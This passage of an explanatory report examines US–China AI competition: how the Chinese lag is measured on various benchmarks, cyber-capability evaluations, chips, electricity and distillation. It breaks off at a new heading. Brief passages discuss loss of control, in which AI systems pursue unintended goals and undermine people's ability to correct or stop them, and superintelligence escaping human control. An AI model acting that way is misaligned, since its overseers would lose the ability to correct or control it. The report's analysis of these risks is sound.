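# Great-power competition in AI, and whether a lagging state's catch-up would change the long run

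## What would it mean for a lagging state to catch up in AI?

The United States and China are the two main powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and both treat it as a source of economic and military strength. American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable systems. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba are months behind. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), estimates the gap at six to nine months, though other estimates differ. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three leading American companies and dozens of Chinese developers that take turns near the top.

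The United States and its allies restrict China's access to the best chips and the machines that make them. Many who support these restrictions believe advanced AI will turn out better in the long run if the United States stays ahead. Of those who hold other views, some think the world would be safer if China caught up, some think it would be more dangerous, and some think very little would change.

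The frontier is the set of the most capable AI systems at a given date. The leader is the state whose developers make these systems, and a laggard is a rival state whose best systems are less capable. The lag is the time the laggard takes to reach a level of capability after the leader has reached it. Catch-up is the shrinking of that lag towards zero, by any means. These terms apply to any pair of states, so if Chinese developers took the lead tomorrow, the United States would be the laggard.

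A lag measured in months does not correspond to a fixed gap in ability. If progress doubles in speed while the lag stays at six months, the laggard's systems end up about twice as far behind in what they can do. A ranking doesn't show this, because it covers a single day. The Korea Times reported in *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) that Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. By September it had dropped to ninth because American companies had released newer models.

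### Models, industry and armed forces

Catching up can mean matching the leading state's AI models, its compute and industry, or its military use of AI. A state can do any one of these without the others.

Two states have equal models when the best system in each can do the same things. On some tests this has nearly happened. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found the top American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026. This need not contradict Wang, since a few points can take months to make up. A laggard can also reach equal models cheaply. It can adopt an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it. Or it can use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy part of its ability.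 The Korea Times reported that in September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, which in practice means advanced chips and the electricity to power them. The gap in compute is much larger. Wang puts US capacity at roughly seven times China's. If both countries had the same model, American companies could still run about seven times as many copies of it to write software, look for security holes or do AI research. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a qualitative model of competition between nations, ties a state's AI power to its total computing capability, with electricity, water and infrastructure as further needs.

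China, though, is ahead in some areas of industry. SAN's *The US is winning the AI race* reports that China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, against 54 in the United States. According to Business Today, China also installs more industrial robots, but American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, more than twenty times the recorded Chinese investment. Stanford warns that the Chinese figure probably leaves out much state money. In Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development* in 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, put the American lead in models at three to six months and called models only the surface of a larger competition.

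Equal military use means that AI adds as much to one state's armed strength as to the other's. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists military capabilities that people expect from AI, such as cyberattacks that could disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, coordinated drone swarms, missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence, and new weapons of mass destruction. Having a good model isn't enough to gain these capabilities. An army also has to buy the systems, test them and learn to fight with them, so a state with slightly weaker models could gain the advantage if its army moved faster. Outsiders would also struggle to tell which state was ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, so two governments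 may look at the same facts and disagree about who is stronger.

A lagging state could catch up in models, compute, or military power, and each would have different effects. When rival states' models are equally capable, developers are under pressure to hurry. Whether a lead in AI research can compound depends heavily on compute, and a state's ability to coerce others depends on its armed forces. An argument from test scores to the balance of power therefore also needs to account for compute and armed forces.

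### What counts as the long run

Arguments about the long run mostly concern systems more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it more strictly, as covering all or almost all cognitive tasks. Such differences in definition partly explain why a few researchers say AGI has already arrived while others expect it to take decades. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at most cognitive work.

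Four outcomes could still matter generations later. The one with the least precedent is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals nobody intended and people can no longer correct or stop them. Bengio and colleagues explain that this would require AI systems to have the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity. Rivalry between states can directly create that opportunity, because a government that fears falling behind has a reason to put AI in charge of important things early. Experts disagree widely about the danger. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will detect problems in time.

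War between great powers is the familiar danger, and it is worse here because both states have nuclear weapons. It could start by accident in a crisis, or with a preventive attack, in which a state uses force now because it expects the balance of power to shift against it later.

Most talk of "winning" the AI race implies that one state or group could entrench its rule. This would depend on a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power so large that its holder could impose its will on all others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term in 2014, meant advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". That is a very high bar. In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still could not impose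 the governments it wanted. A state that did gain such an advantage might produce lock-in, a distribution of power or a set of values that is practically impossible to reverse. Power could also end up with a few people within a state. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States. The same worry applies wherever there is state control of AI, meaning a government's power, through ownership, command or law, to decide what the most capable systems are built and used for.

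The last outcome is harder to put a probability on. Even if the world avoids all three disasters, somebody's values will shape what follows through the laws, institutions and AI systems that survive the transition, and a peaceful future can still be much worse than it might have been.

### The question in steps

Whether catch-up would be good or bad depends on several questions, which people tend to answer as if they were one. Mateusz found the same habit in the case for an American race to superintelligence and split that case into four claims: that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage; that it would be good for the United States to have one; that the United States can get one soon enough to justify the investment; and that racing is still its best option after rivals react. A reader can accept the first three and reject the last, since China might respond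 to an American crash programme with one of its own or with an attack.

Catch-up also involves separate questions. The first is whether a lagging state can close the gap at all, and in what sense. It might match the leader's models within a year but need a decade to match its chip industry.

The effect of catching up also depends on whether a lead gives lasting power. Amadori and colleagues describe a school of thought in which AI takes over AI research, the leader's advantage compounds, and nobody can catch up afterwards. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a lead would grow so large, since following the frontier is easier than advancing it and rivals can steal models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) also questions the assumption that a head start lasts. If leads fade quickly, there would be little domination for a lagging state to prevent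 by catching up.

Catch-up could make rule by one power less likely but haste more likely. How much haste depends partly on enmity, which in formal models of technology races means how much worse a state finds its rival's victory than its own. Loss of control would remain a concern even if AI could not reliably give one government lasting control of the world, because, as Mateusz notes, an AI system might still be able to wreck civilisation.

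The period in which a lagging state closes the gap may be more or less dangerous than the parity that follows, and trying to hold that state back has drawbacks whether or not it works. Catching up also need not mean racing for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign, at least in public, that China is trying to reach it before the United States.

### An example with invented numbers

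This calculation uses invented probabilities to show how the steps fit together. Suppose that under a clear leader the chance of losing control of AI is 10%, the chance of a great-power war is 5%, and the chance of entrenched rule is 20%. Suppose also that at most one of these outcomes can happen and that all three are equally bad. After catch-up, developers hurry more and the two states clash more often, but neither can dominate the other.

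| Outcome | Clear leader | After catch-up | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 10% | 15% | +5 |
| Great-power war | 5% | 8% | +3 |
| Entrenched rule | 20% | 10% | −10 |
| Any of the three | 35% | 33% | −2 |

With these figures, catch-up slightly lowers the total risk, because it cuts the risk of entrenched rule by ten points and adds eight points elsewhere. If the risk of losing control of AI after catch-up were 17% instead of 15%, catch-up would leave the total unchanged. At 18%, the total would be 36%, and catch-up would make the world more dangerous. Nobody can estimate the risk of losing control of AI to within two or three percentage points, so anyone who is confident about whether catch-up raises or lowers the total risk must believe that at least one of the changes is large.

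Assuming that the outcomes are exclusive makes little difference. If they are independent instead, catch-up lowers the chance of at least one disaster from 31.6% to 29.6%, which is the same two-point improvement. The result depends much more on the assumption that the outcomes are equally bad. Someone who thinks entrenched rule is only half as bad as the other two, perhaps because people survive it and empires have fallen before, should give its probability half weight. The weighted total is then 25% under a clear leader and 28% after catch-up, so catch-up now looks worse, even though none of the underlying probabilities has changed.

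The values that shape the future can also reverse the comparison. In the table, the world escapes disaster 65% of the time under a clear leader and 67% of the time after catch-up. If a disaster counts as worth nothing, catch-up is worse overall when worse values make the futures that escape disaster more than about 3% less good on average. If those futures are better after catch-up, the case for it is stronger.

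### Where people stand

Much of the public debate concerns one row of that table, or whether the table makes sense at all. Those who want the United States to stay ahead, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, hope that a coalition of democracies can build a lead large enough to set the terms for everyone else. Supporters of balancing, which means keeping rival states close enough in power that none can dominate, expect a stronger lagging state to protect the world from a single ruler. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between the two powers makes both war and loss of control more likely. Critics of state control think advanced AI is dangerous in the hands of any government.

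Amadori and colleagues describe two other camps who think it matters less which state is ahead. One expects superintelligence to escape human control no matter who builds it. The other expects AI to take over a great deal of human work but never give one state the means to prevail over the rest.

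## How far behind the United States are China and other countries?

In 2026, most estimates of the lag in months put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. News reports often give percentages instead, which make the gap look much smaller, and some analysts think China has already caught up. Developers in other countries are further behind, unless Google DeepMind counts as partly British because it is based in London, though its owner is American.

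Much of the disagreement about the size of the gap comes from the choice of test. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was about six weeks behind the American frontier on one popular index and about five months behind on another.

### Finding an older American model at the same level

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A Chinese model's lag is the time since an American model first reached the same score. On this measure, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, and American developers have built every model at the frontier.

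Epoch combines test results using item response theory, a method from educational and psychological testing. A simple average would be misleading because some tests are much harder than others and few models have been run on all of them. Item response theory treats each model as having a single level of ability, and each test as having a difficulty and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. Epoch then looks for the values that best predict all the scores it has. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 (2026) prefers this method to indexes with hand-chosen weights because it accounts for each test's difficulty.

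An average over three years is a safer measure of the lag than the figure for any one model. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, came out on 6 November 2025 and scored 145.1. Google's best model of March 2025 had scored 144.0, and OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April, so the lag was about seven months. But Epoch's error range for Kimi K2 Thinking runs from 142.8 to 147.0. If the true figure is at the bottom of that range, the model was roughly level with OpenAI's o1 of December 2024, and the lag was more than ten months.

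People sometimes quote a second Epoch AI figure, the gap between open-weight and closed models, as China's lag. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months, or 8 index points, behind the best closed ones. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but the figure compares ways of releasing a model, so a closed Chinese model would count with the closed models. It also covers only a few months of 2026. Converting points into months at the average rate can be far off, because progress comes in jumps. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months rather than four.

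### The American government's tests

In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro through nine tests covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

CAISI uses a simpler form of item response theory. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so the probability depends only on the difference between the two. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14. On a task that V4 solves half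 the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

The results vary a great deal from test to test. These are six of the nine:

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 90% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 87% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench | Software | 78% | 41% | 44% |
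| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 32% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | no result | 46% |

V4 is close to GPT-5.5 on the mathematics and science tests and on SWE-Bench Verified, but far behind on PortBench, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI gives each subject equal weight but used only one test each for cybersecurity and abstract reasoning. The three tests with the widest gaps therefore carry half the total weight, going by the nine tests alone. DeepSeek chose different tests for its own technical report, and on those V4 looks about level with American models that were then two months old.

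Some people distrust CAISI's result because of who produced it. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and points out that CAISI's chart shows the gap widening while the independent company Artificial Analysis finds it roughly steady. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls on chips. When CAISI announced its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, in 2025, it added warnings about censorship and national security to the test results.

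Others object to the private tests. One of them, CAISI's own unpublished PortBench, asks a model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. Outsiders can't check whether such a test happens to suit American models. According to Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026), a popular thread on the forum Hacker News called the evaluation a "hit piece" and complained about the choice of tests.

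In its defence, CAISI says it chose its tests before it had any results. It also ran V4 with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out a mistake in the set-up. This only partly answers the objection, since an office that wanted a particular result could have chosen tests to suit it from the start. Epoch's finding of a similar lag is more reassuring, because Epoch is not a government body. CAISI also published findings in DeepSeek's favour, including that V4 cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests.

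A better reason for caution is that China's apparent gain of two months may come as much from a change of tests as from a better model. CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the Chinese model, released in June, about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That is a lag of six months, compared with eight for V4. Yet the two Chinese models scored within about two points of each other on seven of the eight tests that both took. The exception was a cybersecurity test, on which GLM-5.2 scored 39% and V4 scored 32%. The GLM-5.2 assessment also has no test of abstract reasoning, which was one of V4's weak subjects.

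### Contaminated tests and self-reported scores

CAISI writes private tests because the questions and answers of public ones can end up in training data, and a model may then score well from memory. V4 trails GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and by 34 on PortBench, which is private. The difference may be due to this contamination, or PortBench may be harder and so separate models that the public test no longer can. It is not evidence that Chinese developers in particular train on the tests, because GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, scores almost the same as V4 on both.

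Developers also choose which of their own scores to publish and how to run the tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 based on standard coding tests, but on PortBench, CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 42% and Opus 4.8 at 61%. The wording of the instructions also affects results. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied.

American companies also report inflated scores. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) compares 194 self-reported scores with independent results for the same model on the same test. The developers' figures were 5 percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. The exaggeration therefore roughly cancels out when both sides report their own scores, but not when someone compares a Chinese company's own figure with an independent figure for an American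 model. Those 5 points are large relative to the gap between the two countries, which SPAR estimates at 1.4% to 6.8%, depending on the measure.

### What the percentages mean

Stanford's 2.7% comes from a public leaderboard where people see two models' answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. The leaderboard converts these votes into ratings like those used in chess. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model was rated 39 points above the best Chinese one, which implies that users would prefer Anthropic's model about 56% of the time (1/(1 + 10^(−39/400))).

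The percentage means very little, because the zero of the rating scale is arbitrary and only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Ratings at the top of the leaderboard are around 1,450, so a gap of 39 points is 2.7%. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would lower that percentage to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would raise it to 8.7%, without changing which answers users prefer.

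The 56% is a useful measure of what people like, but probably a weaker measure of performance on the hardest tasks, because both models can answer most everyday questions well. This also helps explain why Stanford and Epoch seem to contradict each other. Business Today quotes Stanford as finding that the two countries have "traded the lead multiple times since early 2025", while on Epoch's index the United States never lost it.

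Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research company, publishes another percentage that the press often repeats, which compares the scores of American and Chinese models on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles. The gap was 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that it was 3% by October, when DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4.

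A score out of 100 has a meaningful zero, so the percentage gap is not arbitrary. It is small partly because both models do well. DeepSeek's model fell 18.9 points short of 100 and Anthropic's fell 16.6 short, so DeepSeek's shortfall was 14% larger. Harder questions might have separated them further. The percentage gap also compares only the best model from each country, and only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese.

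### Kimi K3 on two indexes

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and scaling01 calculated how far it lagged the American frontier on two indexes. The lag was a month and a half on Artificial Analysis's index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's, where a preliminary score of 155.5 put K3 between OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro.

The difference comes from which tasks each index weights most heavily. K3 is very good at short coding problems and at tasks for AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. Together these make up 58% of Artificial Analysis's weighting. K3 is much weaker on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, where it was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model. Moonshot's own list of 35 tests is skewed in the same way, with 24 testing either vision or agents and none testing cybersecurity. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35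 and the newer Claude Fable 5 on 12.

Forecasts also depend on which tests are used. Extending the trends, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index but never on Epoch's. Anyone who says that China is or isn't catching up should therefore specify the tests they are relying on.

After K3 came out, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI". Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes him as saying that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a lag of six to eight months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, reports that the Tsinghua University professor Zhang Yaqin puts the lag at two to three months. Both claims are close to right for coding, but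 as descriptions of general ability they are hard to reconcile with Epoch's or CAISI's results.

David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, changed his mind within weeks. In June 2026 he said the United States led by six to nine months, as Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports. On 2 July, The Next Web (2026) quoted him as calling GLM-5.2 "as good as the currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic". Six days later, CAISI published its assessment, which put the model at the level of December 2025.

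### Hacking ability

Governments worry most about cyberattacks, where the measured lag is somewhat shorter. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran 70 tests of narrow cyber skills on leading open-weight models. It concluded that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro perform like closed models from four to seven months earlier, as quoted in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months before it. Separate tests by the US government's CAISI support this finding, since they matched GLM-5.2's cyber ability to the same model.

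The lag was a little longer on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step, and which resemble a real attack more closely than short exercises do. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 attacked a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

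The institutes also asked K3 to write working attacks for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious result, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The most capable American models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws. So a model that lags by a few months can still fail completely at a dangerous task that the leading models complete about half the time.

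### Models that companies hold back

Most of these comparisons date a model from its public release, but companies have better models before the public does. Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced it on 7 April but restricted access, and the public got a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, only in June. Measuring the lag from June would leave out more than three months of Anthropic's lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months, its author's personal estimate, to the usual figure for this reason. It also cites evidence that Chinese companies tend to release their models quickly.

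Restricted models can be much stronger in particular areas. CAISI had access to one, Mythos Preview, which did only slightly better than GPT-5.5 on PortBench but scored 57% on writing attacks for the browser flaws, against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2. CAISI tested the American models without some of the safeguards that ordinary users face, so their scores show what they could do for their developers, or for a government that a developer chose to help.

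China's lag can be measured by how long it will need to match Mythos, which scaling01 calls the forward-looking gap, or by how old an American model has to be to match China's best, the backward-looking gap. Estimates put Mythos at about 161 on Epoch's index. On the trend up to July 2026, Chinese models would reach that level in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos, with a likely range of nine to 14 months. K3's backward-looking gap in the same analysis was about five months. A big American advance lengthens the forward-looking gap immediately but doesn't change the backward-looking gap until the next Chinese model comes out.

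Chinese developers have unreleased models too. Alibaba, for instance, previewed Qwen3.8-Max in July, The Korea Times reported. If a Chinese company or the armed forces kept a stronger system secret, none of these tests would detect it. The evidence that Chinese companies release models early makes a large hidden lead unlikely, but it concerns commercial models, so we can infer little from it about military ones.

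### The second half of 2026

Timing contributed a lot to Kimi K3's fall from third place to ninth. Moonshot announced it a week after OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had few newer competitors until Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) released their next models.

A lag measured in months moves similarly. It is shortest when a strong Chinese model appears, then grows by a month every month until a better one follows. If K3 was five months behind in mid-July and no Chinese developer had improved on it by mid-September, China would then have been seven months behind. Claims that China has caught up tend to come just after a big Chinese release, when the lag is shortest.

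By late November the leading models on Artificial Analysis's index were further apart. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports a score of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is 28% lower. Less than two months earlier, Bloomberg Intelligence had reported a gap of 3% on LiveBench. Artificial Analysis changed its method between July and November, so comparing its scores from those months is not a reliable way to measure how much the gap grew. Ahmed cites Epoch's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag and thinks it could grow to nine months under American export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

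Other estimates from the second half of the year are similar. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests, and ChinaTalk puts it at six to seven months, before adjusting for unreleased models. ChinaTalk relies mainly on Epoch, so its figure is not independent confirmation. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives a wider range of three to 12 months in a report that Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) presented to Chinese readers.

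American politicians had not agreed on how to describe the gap by then. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) called the performance of Chinese models "near-frontier" but attributed much of their apparent progress to copying from American ones. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that anxiety about China has little to do with these measurements. She says evaluations have put Chinese models months behind for a year, yet people in Washington keep saying that China is about to win, because they are thinking of its electricity supply, talent or factories. The best estimate of the gap in general ability at the end of 2026 seems to be six to eight months, and perhaps two months more if unreleased American models count.

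### Other countries

The best-known AI developer in the European Union is Mistral AI, in France. Its Mistral Medium 3 scored 134.9 on Epoch's index in May 2025. OpenAI had passed that level with o1-mini in September 2024, which put Mistral about eight months behind. But the error range for Mistral's score extends down to 124.9, about the level of the original GPT-4 from March 2023, which would mean a lag of more than two years. Mistral also trailed China's DeepSeek, whose R1 had scored 139.3 four months earlier. Mistral may have gained or lost ground since May 2025. The rest of Europe has the money and talent to compete but has shown no serious interest in doing so, according to scaling01.

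The United Kingdom's position depends on whether Google DeepMind counts as British. Epoch AI lists the company under both the United States and the United Kingdom. DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in November 2025, ahead of the 152.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a month later, so counting it as British would have put the United Kingdom at the frontier that winter. But Google owns the company and controls its models. By July 2026, Google's models had also fallen behind the Chinese ones on Artificial Analysis's index, according to scaling01. The British government's strength is in testing, through UK AISI.

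South Korea (LG's research laboratory), Japan (Sakana AI), the Gulf states (Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models), India (Sarvam AI) and Russia (Sber and Yandex) have their own AI developers. None of the lag estimates above covers them. The Korea Times lists only American companies ahead of Kimi K3 in September, which suggests that none of these countries had a model near the top.

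Governments in these countries can still use strong models that their own companies couldn't build. Moonshot planned to make Kimi K3 open-weight by 27 July 2026, and nobody needs permission from China or the United States to run an open-weight model. On Epoch's figures, the best open-weight models are about four months behind the frontier, which is probably much closer than most of these countries could get alone. These countries' position would worsen quickly if Chinese developers stopped publishing the weights of their best models.

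## What lets a lagging state close the gap, and what holds it back?

The United States has roughly seven to ten times as much compute as China, yet the best Chinese models are only six to eight months behind. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog essay with figures from 2025, puts the compute advantage at ten to one and estimates that this by itself amounts to a lead of one to two years. The estimate is rough, partly because American companies use much of their compute to serve customers instead of training new models. But it suggests that Chinese developers make up several months by getting more out of their chips and learning from the companies ahead of them.

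### Chips

China can't yet make enough good chips. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his testimony to a US House committee, Chan (2026) says the factories are the main bottleneck. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print very fine circuits with light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it isn't allowed to sell them to China. Chinese factories therefore use an older type of machine and print each layer in several passes, which makes more of the chips faulty and raises the cost of each working chip.

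Chinese chip output is growing anyway. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and its smaller rival Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000. Chinese chipmakers hope to increase their production of advanced chips fivefold within a year or two. Chan reports that domestic chips made up nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90% before 2023. This shift in market share overstates China's progress, because export controls removed many Nvidia chips from the market, which would have raised the Chinese share even without any increase in Chinese production.

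Huawei's individual chips are still much weaker than Nvidia's, so it connects hundreds of them into one system, which uses more electricity for the same work. It is unclear whether these systems can run without failures long enough to train a leading model. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, but Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away.

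### Electricity, money, researchers and data

China does better on some other inputs. The investment, model, paper and patent figures below come from Stanford's AI Index, as reported in CIW News' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026).

| Input | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Generating capacity added in 2025 | 54 GW | over 540 GW |
| Private AI investment in 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
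| Notable AI models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 |
| Share of the world's AI papers in 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% |
| Share of AI patents granted in 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% |

Electricity is China's biggest advantage. Chan cites an International Energy Agency forecast that American data centres will use 426 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of about 49 gigawatts. About 80% of the capacity China added in 2025 was solar and wind, which produce well below their maximum most of the time. Even if all the plants added that year ran at only a fifth of capacity on average, they would supply 108 gigawatts, more than twice what American data centres are expected to need in 2030. For now, the extra power helps China mainly by making inefficient chips affordable to run. It would help far more if China had enough chips to use it.

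Counting Chinese state money would narrow the gap in AI investment but still leave the United States far ahead. CIW News says it would bring the two countries considerably closer, citing an estimated $184 billion that government funds put into AI companies, but that total covers 2000 to 2023, or about $8 billion a year. Even if the funds had spent it all in the last ten of those years, adding $18 billion a year to China's private investment would leave the United States ahead by about nine to one. Spending by the largest companies is also unequal. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

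A shortage of researchers probably explains little of China's lag. China accounted for 33 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2021 and 41 in 2024. It also leads in patents, but American patents receive more than half of all citations from later AI patents. The United States used to benefit from attracting foreign researchers, but the number who move there has fallen by 89% since 2017.

American and Chinese developers can both collect text from the public internet. Good examples of difficult work, such as a long programming task done correctly, are harder to get, which is one reason Chinese developers want answers from American models. China may have the advantage in data for robots. Its local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to produce training data, and the Chinese company Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

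### Learning from the leader's work

Reading published research is the easiest way to learn from a competitor. Chinese developers have relied heavily on "mixture of experts" designs, which save compute by using only part of the model on each piece of text. They also publish many improvements of their own. DeepSeek, for example, found a way for a model to keep track of long texts with less compute, and Z.ai adopted it. But American companies can read Chinese papers too, and apply the same ideas with ten times the compute. Astral Codex Ten finds no strong evidence that Chinese models are more compute-efficient than American ones, and says most claims that they are come from miscounting chips. Published research thus keeps a lagging state from falling behind in methods but doesn't make up for a shortage of chips. It may also become less useful, since American companies now publish less of their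 best work.

Open-weight models do little to help China catch up, because most of the best ones are already Chinese, and American companies keep their strongest models closed.

People who change employers bring knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which experiments failed. This matters especially in chipmaking, where much of the skill is in getting complicated machines to work reliably. Reuters reported that former ASML engineers had worked on the Shenzhen prototype.

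Theft can provide similar knowledge. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. Stealing a leading model's trained parameters would be more serious, because the thief would immediately have the same model. The thief would still need enough chips to run many copies. It would also fall behind again when the leader trained a better model, unless it had learned to build one itself.

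### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong model, keeps the best answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents carried by The Straits Times, describes a typical case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method was attractive because developers could pay for a difficult answer once and reuse it repeatedly.

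Distillation mostly helps with post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a model to do particular tasks well. A few thousand good answers can help at that stage, but they can't replace pretraining, which gives the model its basic abilities and requires an enormous amount of text and a great deal of compute.

The known campaigns copied little text compared with the amount used in pretraining. According to Lawfare, Anthropic claimed in February 2026 that Chinese developers had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If the average exchange produced 2,000 tokens (the words and parts of words that models read and write), the total would be 32 billion, or about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model. The value of the copied text would have to come from its quality, particularly in answers that showed the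 steps of the model's reasoning.

### The American accusations and China's reply

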